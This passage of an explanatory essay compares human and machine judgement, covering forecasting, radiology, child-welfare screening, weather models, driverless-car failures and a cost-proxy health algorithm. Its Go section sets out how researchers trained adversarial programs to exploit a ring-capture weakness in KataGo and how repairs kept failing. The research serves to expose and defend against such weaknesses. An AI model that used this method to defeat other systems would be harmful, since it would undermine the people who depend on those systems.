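| Machine's forecast plus the nurse's adjustment for home | 3 |

The machine's error of 5 comes from the patient's home (2² = 4) and chance (1). Most of the nurse's error comes from how she treats the record, since she adjusts by one day when she should adjust by 2 or 6. Removing that adjustment from her forecast leaves her view of the patient's home, and adding this to the machine's forecast cuts its error from 5 to 3. Her colleague has a similar score, and both nurses do far worse than the machine, but the same procedure applied to the colleague's forecasts leaves only random noise, which can't improve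 the machine's forecast.

The value of the nurse's knowledge depends on how it is used in the final forecast. If a patient's record points to 6 extra days but the patient has nobody at home, we should expect 8. The machine forecasts 6 and the nurse, on average, forecasts 2. Averaging the two equally gives 4, which lowers the machine's forecast even though the nurse's private information was a reason to raise it. Over all patients, equal averaging gives an error of 6.75, worse than the machine alone. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to do this, averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's at a constant weight whether or not they have information it lacks.

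*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* suggests avoiding this problem by asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information they have that it does not use. The nurse would answer "a day longer", and her poor handling of the record would not affect the forecast. The paper proves that, because people are inconsistent, asking for an adjustment leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast.

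### What goes unrecorded

Some facts are available only to people who are present. A doctor sees that a patient looks exhausted, a judge sees how a defendant behaves in court, and a mechanic feels a vibration that no sensor measures. Other facts come out only in conversation. Patients tell doctors things that no form covers, and a neighbour who rings a child-welfare hotline may describe what she heard through the wall last night.

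Machines also miss what has only just happened. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a strike at a supplier, a weather event and a competitor with supply problems. A system that forecasts next week's sales from past sales has no record of them. Local knowledge may also go unrecorded for years, because everyone there knows it and nobody thinks to write it down. For example, a shop manager knows that the car park floods in heavy rain, and a social worker knows which grandmother really looks after the children.

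People can easily believe, wrongly, that they know something the machine was never told. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, describe how sales planners find a story for every movement in a graph. For example, planners say that sales rose because customers were stocking up before a price increase, and that customers didn't stock up before the previous year's increase because interest rates were high. An explanation that can fit either result doesn't help predict which will happen, however much the planner knows about the customers.

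### What patient history adds to an X-ray

Researchers can measure what private information is worth by giving it to some people and withholding it from others. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had learned from 224,316 X-rays and used nothing else.

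A patient's history could matter when reading an X-ray. A cloudy patch may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pneumonia is the likely cause, but without a cough the same image is more likely to mean cancer.

Five experienced chest specialists provided the standard of comparison. Access to the history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and this standard by 4.0%, which is only about 0.01 of a gap of about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average includes many patients for whom the history made no difference, and some of the treating doctors' notes contained no clinical information. The specialists had also seen the histories, so moving closer to their judgements may not be quite the same as moving closer to the truth. Agarwal and colleagues reply that most of these conditions have no definitive test, and that doctors order the tests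 that do exist only for selected patients.

The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing these predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the AI was unsure. Seeing the predictions would not have made a radiologist less accurate if she had used them correctly, since she could always have disregarded them. The best combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own judgement would have beaten 86% of radiologists, so the radiologists had something to add to the AI but combined the two badly.

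### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes. To describe them, they use odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. In their model, a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction reaches a final judgement of

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(her own odds).

The strength of the evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. Someone who combined everything correctly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1 and would count only what the AI added to what she already knew. In the version that best fitted the radiologists, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. They gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own view, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect, the reverse of automation bias. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same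 tendency in a new experiment.

Their other mistake, called correlation neglect, was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a certain shadow is four times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. The odds are 1 to 9 before the radiologist looks and 4 to 9 once she sees the shadow, which is a probability of 31%. The AI detects the same shadow and also gives 31%. If it used nothing else, its prediction adds no information, and she should stay at 31%. If she treats it as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 9, and arrives at 64%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would end at about 41%, because her distrust of the AI reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

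Underweighting the AI could not by itself have made the radiologists worse, because they would still have moved in the right direction, just not far enough. Correlation neglect, however, can move people the wrong way. Suppose a radiologist looks at the shadow and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI gives 30%. The AI's figure is above the 10% base rate, so if she treats it as separate evidence, she will raise her estimate. But the AI's lower figure is based on the same shadow, which is a reason to lower her estimate. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correct use of the evidence would have lowered them. In 22.5% of assessments, ignoring the overlap pointed a radiologist in the wrong direction, and in these the AI's help moved estimates further from the specialists' standard.

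Two separate pieces of evidence can be far more valuable together than either is alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare disease that a doctor should treat only when she is sure enough. Suppose it affects one patient in 1,000 and the threshold for treatment is 50%. Signs at the bedside multiply the odds by 50, which raises the probability to about 5%. An AI that finds an equally strong but unrelated pattern in the laboratory results also reaches about 5%. Neither finding alone would justify treatment, but together they raise the probability to 71%.

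Amin and colleagues measure this with the marginal value of information, which is how much a source could reduce the expected loss beyond what the decision-maker can already achieve. They apply it to an AI that helps a person, but it works equally well for a person who helps an AI. On the ward, the first nurse's rescaled forecast would cut the error from 25 to 13 without a machine, a value of 12. With the machine, its marginal value is only 2. Her colleague's forecast would be worth 8 without a machine and nothing with one. A hospital that hired forecasters for accuracy alone could therefore end up with people whose information the machine already has.

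The overlap also affects whether a person should see the machine's answer at all. In the theory of Amin and colleagues, someone who ignores the correlation between her evidence and the AI's still gains from an AI whose evidence is mostly new to her. With more overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and only a strong one improves them. When the overlap is very high, seeing the AI's answer never helps, and it is best to let either the person or the machine decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude from their data that most cases should go to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI without a radiologist. Both conclusions assume that people go on misusing the machine's answer. If radiologists learned to combine it properly with their own evidence, joint decisions would be worthwhile in many more cases.

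### What sales planners add to a forecast

Sales forecasting provides much more evidence from ordinary work. Companies use software to predict demand for each product, and planners then change the figures, ostensibly because they know about a promotion or another event that the software does not take into account. Fildes and Goodwin collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in Britain, interviewed the planners and sat in on their meetings. Planners changed 75% of the software's forecasts on average, and 91% at a food manufacturer.

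In the three companies that were not retailers, these changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference and sometimes made the forecasts less accurate. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have reliable information about something important, because managers will notice if a large change goes wrong. Many of the small changes seemed to serve only to show that planners were doing their jobs. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings changed more of the early forecasts and then, as they tired, accepted the later ones with little scrutiny.

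Downward changes also helped much more than upward ones, and more than a third of the upward changes moved the forecast the wrong way. If the planners had made only their downward changes, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. A planner who hears about a coming promotion has information the machine lacks, but it comes from the people most eager to believe the promotion will work.

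At the fourth company, a retailer, upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But its planners were often estimating how much stock would be enough to avoid running out, so their figures were bound to look too high as forecasts of likely sales.

Later studies confirm the difference between upward and downward changes but are less encouraging about private information. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, examined 30 million AI forecasts at a large European retailer. Large downward changes were generally more accurate, but planners more often made large upward changes, which were often inaccurate. Overall, the planners did not improve accuracy. A large change shows that a planner is confident, but when the change is upward, that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

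*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes to the algorithm's forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. This is hard to reconcile with the usual justification for letting planners make changes. A minority of changes may still have rested on real knowledge, with their benefit hidden by the other changes, just as good broken-leg overrides could be hidden in a clinician's total score.

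Planners also react to information the software already has. McKinley and colleagues studied about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system. Its managers lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low, and they reacted more strongly to errors by the AI. A manager who notices that forecasts have been running high has useful information, but the software has the same record of errors and could correct for them itself. McKinley's team advise people to step in only when they know of a special event that isn't in the system's data.

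*Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a field experiment in retail in which human intervention added most to long-range AI forecasts under low uncertainty, and least to short-range forecasts under high uncertainty. Much of the movement in volatile sales is random, so a planner who responds to it may only add more error.

*Is Expert Input Valuable?* (2019) compared ways of predicting how long operations would take at a hospital. Models that combined physicians' forecasts with the hospital's data predicted better than models that used either alone, which suggests that the physicians knew something about their operations that the data did not contain.

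### A fault in a child-welfare score

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed what experienced staff do when a machine uses the wrong data. Workers on the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated by software from hundreds of items in public records. A worker who wanted to dismiss one of the highest-risk cases needed a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of real values, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

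De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers sent investigators almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. They were much less successful at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They sent investigators 66% of all cases that the system marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake.

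The workers took some account of the new tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that the correct score would have placed in the mandatory group, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Yet within this group, they investigated cases where the displayed score was far too low about as often as cases where it was right. Some workers may have noticed that a score looked wrong, while others may have formed their own view of the family and found the score unpersuasive without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues can't separate these explanations, but in either case the workers relied on something other than the displayed score.

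The workers had also heard the call, which the score did not include, and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct values. So only part of their advantage came from private information, and the rest came from facts that the designers had meant the machine to have. The workers had learned to read such records before the score was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who started later would do as well.

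Comparing the call workers' decisions with the corrected score shows only that they agreed with a properly working machine, not that they were right about the children. Visits to the families provide some evidence on whether they were right. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case or provided services in more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. But nobody knows what visits would have found in the families that call workers did not refer for investigation, which is the problem of selective labels again.

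### Why not give the machine the missing fact?

The ward example supports Dawes and colleagues' advice to record a useful fact and test it in the formula. The nurse is useful because she knows about the patient's home, but if the form asked one extra question about it, the machine would weigh the answer better than she does. The AI in the radiology experiment also lacked patients' histories for practical reasons. US privacy law requires someone to review medical text by hand before researchers can collect it in large datasets.

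Machines already receive much of the information that only doctors used to have. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study supports use of transformer models to aid image interpretations* reports that in 2023 a group at University Hospital Aachen built a model that uses medical images together with other patient data. Edenmed's *The initial steps of multimodal AI in radiology* describes a model that scored 0.70 with chest X-rays alone and 0.72 with clinical data alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both scores were significantly lower than when it had both kinds of data. By 2026, language models were diagnosing emergency patients from hospital staff's written notes, without anyone coding the notes first. Transcription software can now turn a consultation into text for such a model. Where a hospital connects these sources to the machine, a doctor therefore loses most of the advantage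 she had from reading the notes, looking at the scan or hearing the patient describe his cough.

That last condition matters because a model doesn't gain access to new facts by becoming more capable. Amin and colleagues show that when an AI draws on a fixed pool of sources, the share of its information that a person already has stays roughly the same as the AI improves. For example, a model that gets better at reading chest X-rays still has no information about an allergy recorded only on a patient's bracelet.

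People sometimes learn things too late to enter them into the machine. A patient may turn grey after the last set of readings, or a supplier may announce a strike an hour before the order goes out. In an urgent case, the person who notices may have to act before there is time to enter the new information.

Rare facts used to be a greater obstacle for machines than they are now. A fitted formula, such as the equation for cinema visits, cannot sensibly weigh a fact that never occurred in its data. A language model that is told a man is in a cast can work out from general knowledge that he will probably stay at home. The difficulty is getting someone to notice the cast and report it.

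Doing that with forms takes a lot of work. If, as before, 50 unrelated facts each turn up in one case in 1,000, staff would have to ask every patient 50 questions to be sure of catching them. That makes 50,000 answers for each 1,000 patients, to find about 50 that matter. A nurse who notices the odd thing about a patient avoids almost all of that work, though she will miss some of what a form would have caught. Cameras and microphones would take less work than forms, but they may change what patients say and do. A patient who would quietly tell a nurse that she is afraid to go home might not say it if she knew she was being recorded.

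## Which cases defeat the machine but not a person?

A person sometimes outdoes a machine that usually decides better, even when both have the same facts. This can happen when a case is unlike those the machine was trained on. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training cases and the cases the machine is used on.

Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. A model trained on a hospital's summer patients will get far more flu cases in January. At other times the cases are new, as Covid was in early 2020 for every model then in use. Either way, the machine keeps applying the patterns from its old cases. People also learn from past cases, but someone who understands why a pattern held may notice when that reason no longer applies.

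### Rare cases and good averages

An average error rate that hides a machine's mistakes on rare cases is also a poor guide to how the machine will do if those cases become common. Suppose a machine is wrong in 2% of familiar cases and 60% of strange ones, while a person is wrong in 5% and 10%. If strange cases rise from 1% of the total in an ordinary month to 30% in a crisis, the machine's overall error rate rises from about 2.6% to 19.4%, while the person's rises from about 5% to 6.5%.

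| | Cases | Machine's errors | Person's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month, familiar | 9,900 | 198 | 495 |
| Ordinary month, strange | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| **Ordinary month, all** | 10,000 | 258 | 505 |
| Crisis month, familiar | 7,000 | 140 | 350 |
| Crisis month, strange | 3,000 | 1,800 | 300 |
| **Crisis month, all** | 10,000 | 1,940 | 650 |

In the ordinary month the machine makes about half as many errors as the person. In the crisis it makes three times as many as the person, although neither has become worse at ordinary or strange cases. If *s* is the share of strange cases, the machine's error rate in per cent is 2 + 58*s* and the person's is 5 + 5*s*. The person makes fewer errors overall when *s* is above 3/53, or about 5.7%.

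Training does little to correct the weakness. Cutting the machine's error rate on strange cases from 60% to 50% would prevent 10 errors in an ordinary month, but so, almost, would cutting its error rate on familiar cases from 2% to 1.9%, and there are 99 times as many familiar cases to learn from. Testing may not reveal the weakness either. If a situation turns up once in 10,000 cases, a random test of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing it.

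### How people learned to beat superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture an opposing group by surrounding it. Programs have been stronger than the best professionals for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for positions that such programs handle badly. They targeted KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public, which had learned by playing against itself. One part of its neural network proposes moves and another estimates its chance of winning. The program uses both to search through possible continuations.

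The team trained a second program only to beat KataGo. This attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it had no access to the network's inner workings. It first found a way to make KataGo pass too early and lose on points, which worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then ran the training again. The new attacker found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured all of it.

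The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human player. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the attacker is poor at Go and loses to amateurs.

People could copy the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied records of the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the strategy to beat several other leading programs.

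However, a machine discovered the weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before then. People are better at judging the position once it is on the board. Amateurs easily learn to see that the ring is in danger, whereas KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often until one move before the capture. A mediocre player who was watching and could overrule KataGo could save the ring by recognising the danger, not just by luck. But a system that called her in only when KataGo's estimate became uncertain would usually call her too late.

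Researchers don't fully know why the programs misjudge the ring. KataGo's developer suggested that its type of network, which analyses the board in small patches, had learned a local method for telling whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for large groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this explanation by building a strong Go program on a different type of network, a vision transformer. It lost 78% of its games to an adapted version of the attacker, so the type of network is probably not the cause. Tseng's team consider self-play a likely cause. A program that trains only against itself may never face an opponent that tries to surround such a ring, so its training may never expose the mistake.

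Attempts to repair the programs have worked mainly against attacks that were already known. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from ring positions. The original attacker soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the repaired program. Tseng and colleagues found that a later attacker beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

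Tseng's team also tried nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The final defender usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds. A newly trained attacker then won 81% of games against it, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. This attacker won only 4% of games when the defender searched eight times as many positions, but the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% against a much deeper search.

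Most of the successful new attacks used rings of a different size or shape, or with different stones inside them. Human players find these variations minor and no harder to defend against. They seem to have learned something about rings in general, while the programs learned to handle the particular rings in their training.

The weakness hardly matters in ordinary games, because opponents rarely try to surround a ring like this. But an opponent who knows about it can try to create such a ring in every game. An attacker can therefore choose the share of strange cases in the table above, without waiting for a crisis.

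### Storms outside the record

When a machine handles a case badly, another machine may do better than a person would. Traditional weather models use the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while AI models learn patterns from past weather. The equations still apply to a storm stronger than any on record, but a pattern learned from weaker storms may not.

Sun and colleagues (2025) studied whether AI models can predict cyclones that lie outside their training data, and Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared AI and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking weather. According to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), these studies exposed substantial shortcomings and raised concerns that AI forecasts succeed mainly in conditions the training data represent well. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025)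 tested Pangu-Weather, a Chinese AI model, on typhoons from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better overall than physics-based models did, but worse when a typhoon turned suddenly, as Khanun did in 2023.

More recent models do well on many dangerous storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. The models in operational use improved on a leading physics-based system by a larger proportion near cyclones than worldwide. Sun asked a narrower question, about storms stronger than any in the training data, and most severe storms are not that strong.

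These studies compare machines with each other, so they don't show that a human forecaster would do better in a record-breaking storm. A forecaster with both kinds of model could still help by recognising when to rely on the physics-based one. The typhoon results suggest this would be worth doing if she could tell in advance that a storm was likely to turn, but they don't show whether forecasters can do that.

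### Easy questions about pictures

Machines also make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 136 short problems and three close variants of each, for a total of 544 questions. In one, the test-taker looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those at the front that have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a problem only if at least three out of four people had solved it and at least one of five AI models had failed it at least once in four tries.

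They then asked 18 models each question six times. They used the answers to estimate how often a model would get all four versions of a problem right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

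The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure, which counts a question as correct only if all 16 tries are right. Some drop is inevitable under that rule. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were scattered at random, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It does better because its mistakes are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong, so asking it again seldom helps.

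About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. An AI model sorted the errors, so the shares are approximate, but a second model produced almost the same figure for vision. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the stricter measure by 42 percentage points for mathematical and symbolic questions, but by only 3 points for vision.

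Most of these images show everyday objects, and the study doesn't establish that the models hadn't seen such scenes in training. Another 8% of wrong answers look more like a failure to adapt to an unfamiliar case, because the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle even though the researchers had changed an important detail.

The results don't show that people are better overall, even on questions chosen because models had got them wrong. People were right 91% of the time on the 136 original problems, below the best models' single-try scores on the full set, and the researchers had already removed the problems that people found hardest. They tested each person only once on a problem, so nobody knows how people would score on the stricter measure.

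However, people and models find different things difficult. Before the researchers removed the hardest problems, people were most accurate on vision, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic problems, at 76%. The models got 83% of the original vision problems right and 98% of the mathematical ones. The two groups answered different sets of problems, so only the order of the two categories can be compared, and it was the opposite for the models.

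The kind of task is therefore a useful guide to where a person might help. A person's time is probably better spent counting partly hidden objects in a photograph than checking the machine's arithmetic. How easy a question seems is a much poorer guide, since models were right on 89% of the problems that all four people solved and 93% of those that one person got wrong.

A model's success on similar questions is weak evidence that it will get the next one right. When one of the leading models failed on a problem, it usually failed on only one of the four versions and got the other three right every time. A second model may not catch the mistake, because different models tend to fail on the same version. In one spatial problem, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the other three versions caused little trouble.

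### Driverless cars in a power cut and a flood

Driverless cars have such failures despite a strong safety record. By June 2026 Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles in five areas of the United States with nobody at the wheel. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (841 fewer), and 95% fewer crashes that caused a death or serious injury (55 fewer).

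The company takes the human rates from police crash records and mileage data for the same areas. It leaves out freeways and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also adds an estimate of those that human drivers never report to the police.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, found a smaller but still large advantage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved self-driving cars from several companies. Because companies had to report even very minor incidents until June 2025, the researchers assessed each crash and judged that a reasonable person would not have told the police about 78% of them.

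IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 64 crashes that passed this test in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but the cars had driven relatively few miles there.

The study excluded freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate at the time and where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). We therefore can't infer from its results how safe the cars would be there. The newspaper also notes that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers injury rates because there are fewer people to hurt. This affects the 68% figure less, because that figure includes crashes that injured no one.

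In every category of injury crash that Waymo lists, its cars had fewer crashes than human drivers would have had. The reduction was smallest, at 48%, when one vehicle ran into the back of another. But these categories describe how vehicles collide, not the unusual conditions that can confuse a driverless car, and they leave out cars that stop in the road without hitting anything.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that a choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that these requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in streets already jammed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi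 risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks.

Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during the power cut. City officials said people had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand, and an elected city supervisor described fire engines and buses stuck behind them, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders.

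Police directed traffic at some junctions, and Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over. Waymo has since apologised and agrees with city officials that it relies too much on emergency workers to move disabled cars, according to a summary of a public hearing by the local transport authority, SFCTA.

The cars could usually handle a single dark traffic light, but the company had designed its confirmation requests for smaller power cuts and hadn't allowed for so many requests at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes two minutes to answer. About 33 people working without a break could answer them all. If a power cut raises the rate to ten requests an hour per car, the same cars need about 333 people. A human driver doesn't need anyone's confirmation at a dark light, so she doesn't wait in this queue, though she may still be stuck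 in traffic.

A machine can also detect a hazard and respond to it wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected water across a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and kept going. Navarro and Clayton (2026) report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that the flood swept the car into a creek. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles after one of its robotaxis entered a flooded road in Texas, because they all shared the same software fault. According to documents from the US road safety regulator quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the cars might slow but not stop for deep water on faster roads. A sensible driver who saw that the water was too deep would have turned round, though some human drivers also misjudge floods. One accident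 can't show whether robotaxis or human drivers make this mistake more often.

The failures recorded so far do not come close to outweighing the average gain in safety. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, so the failures would need to have caused hundreds of injuries to cancel the gain. The flood injured nobody. The power cut is harder to assess because delaying a fire engine or ambulance can lead to deaths that don't appear in crash statistics. A stalled fleet could do much more harm in an earthquake, and comparing averages is not enough to decide how to weigh such a disaster against a steady reduction in crashes.

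It makes more sense for people to take over only in conditions such as floods and power cuts than to put a human driver back in every car. A driver in every car would prevent a few rare failures but bring back most of the crashes that the cars now avoid. The San Francisco case shows that occasional takeovers work only if enough people are available when many cars need help at once.

### Unfamiliar situations are hard for people too

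People also do badly in unfamiliar situations, so a case that is strange to the machine suits a person only if the person would do better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles that its designers made unlike anything people or machines would have practised. People solved them in only 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, but leading AI systems scored below 5% when the puzzles came out in 2025. Those AI scores are now old, but they show that people can fail often on new problems and still do far better than the machines of their time.

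Machines can also recognise cases that a person might miss. Scurvy is now rare enough that a doctor may never have seen a case, yet Microsoft's diagnostic system recognised it from the patient's gums and diet. Its model had learned from a large body of medical writing, which probably covered scurvy better than many doctors' experience does. Training data may cover rare cases well and still lack cases that are common in daily life.

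A person is probably most likely to beat the machine on cases that are rare in its training data but familiar from the rest of her life. Someone who has never driven through a flood still knows that deep water can carry things away, and she has been counting partly hidden objects since childhood. Such experience gives her no advantage on a problem that is equally new to her, such as a disease that is in neither her experience nor the machine's training data.

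Another objection is that engineers can train the machine to avoid a failure once they know about it, sometimes quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right on 50% of the problems in *Humanity's First Exam*, and its successor, Fable 5.2, on 74%. After the power cut, Waymo updated its software so that its cars receive information about regional outages and can cross dark junctions more decisively. A software update also reaches a whole fleet, while each human driver has to learn separately.

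Engineers can train a machine only on failures they know about, and the Go programs show that fixing one version of a failure may leave others. Tseng and colleagues think that training a Go program on a large enough collection of attacks may protect it fully. That would be harder on the road, where nobody can list every strange situation in advance or create each one thousands of times for practice.

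Engineers may also need time to repair a failure they understand. Three weeks after the San Antonio accident, Waymo was still working on a full solution, according to The Next Web (2026). In the meantime it updated its maps and tightened the limits on the weather in which its cars could operate. It could do this without predicting exactly how a car would fail in a flood, because it only had to recognise the conditions in which it could not yet trust its cars.

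## When is the machine good at the wrong goal?

A machine can have all the relevant facts, face only familiar cases and still decide badly because its designers scored it on something other than the decision's purpose. A person who scores worse on that measure may decide better if she has the real purpose in mind.

Designers often train a machine on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the goal. They may also measure one aim properly and leave out others. For some work, such as designing an experiment, nobody has a reliable way to score quality except by asking a skilled person to judge it.

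### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so they use software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients for the programme if the algorithm scored them in the top 3%, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

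The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict what their care would cost the next year. It did not use race, and its forecasts were about equally good for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Comparing the algorithm's predictions with actual costs would therefore have revealed little sign of racial bias.

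But the programme was meant for people who were ill, and at the score for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than White patients with the same score. The gap arose because Black patients received less care than equally ill White patients. For the same number of chronic conditions, their care cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

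A more accurate algorithm would not have solved this problem. Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 a year per illness on one group of patients and $1,600 on another. An algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would forecast $8,000 for a patient with four illnesses in the first group and for a patient with five in the second. It would rank them equally, even though the second patient is sicker.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms the same way, each with a different target. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the 3% of patients each algorithm ranked highest, among patients left out of the training data.

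| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

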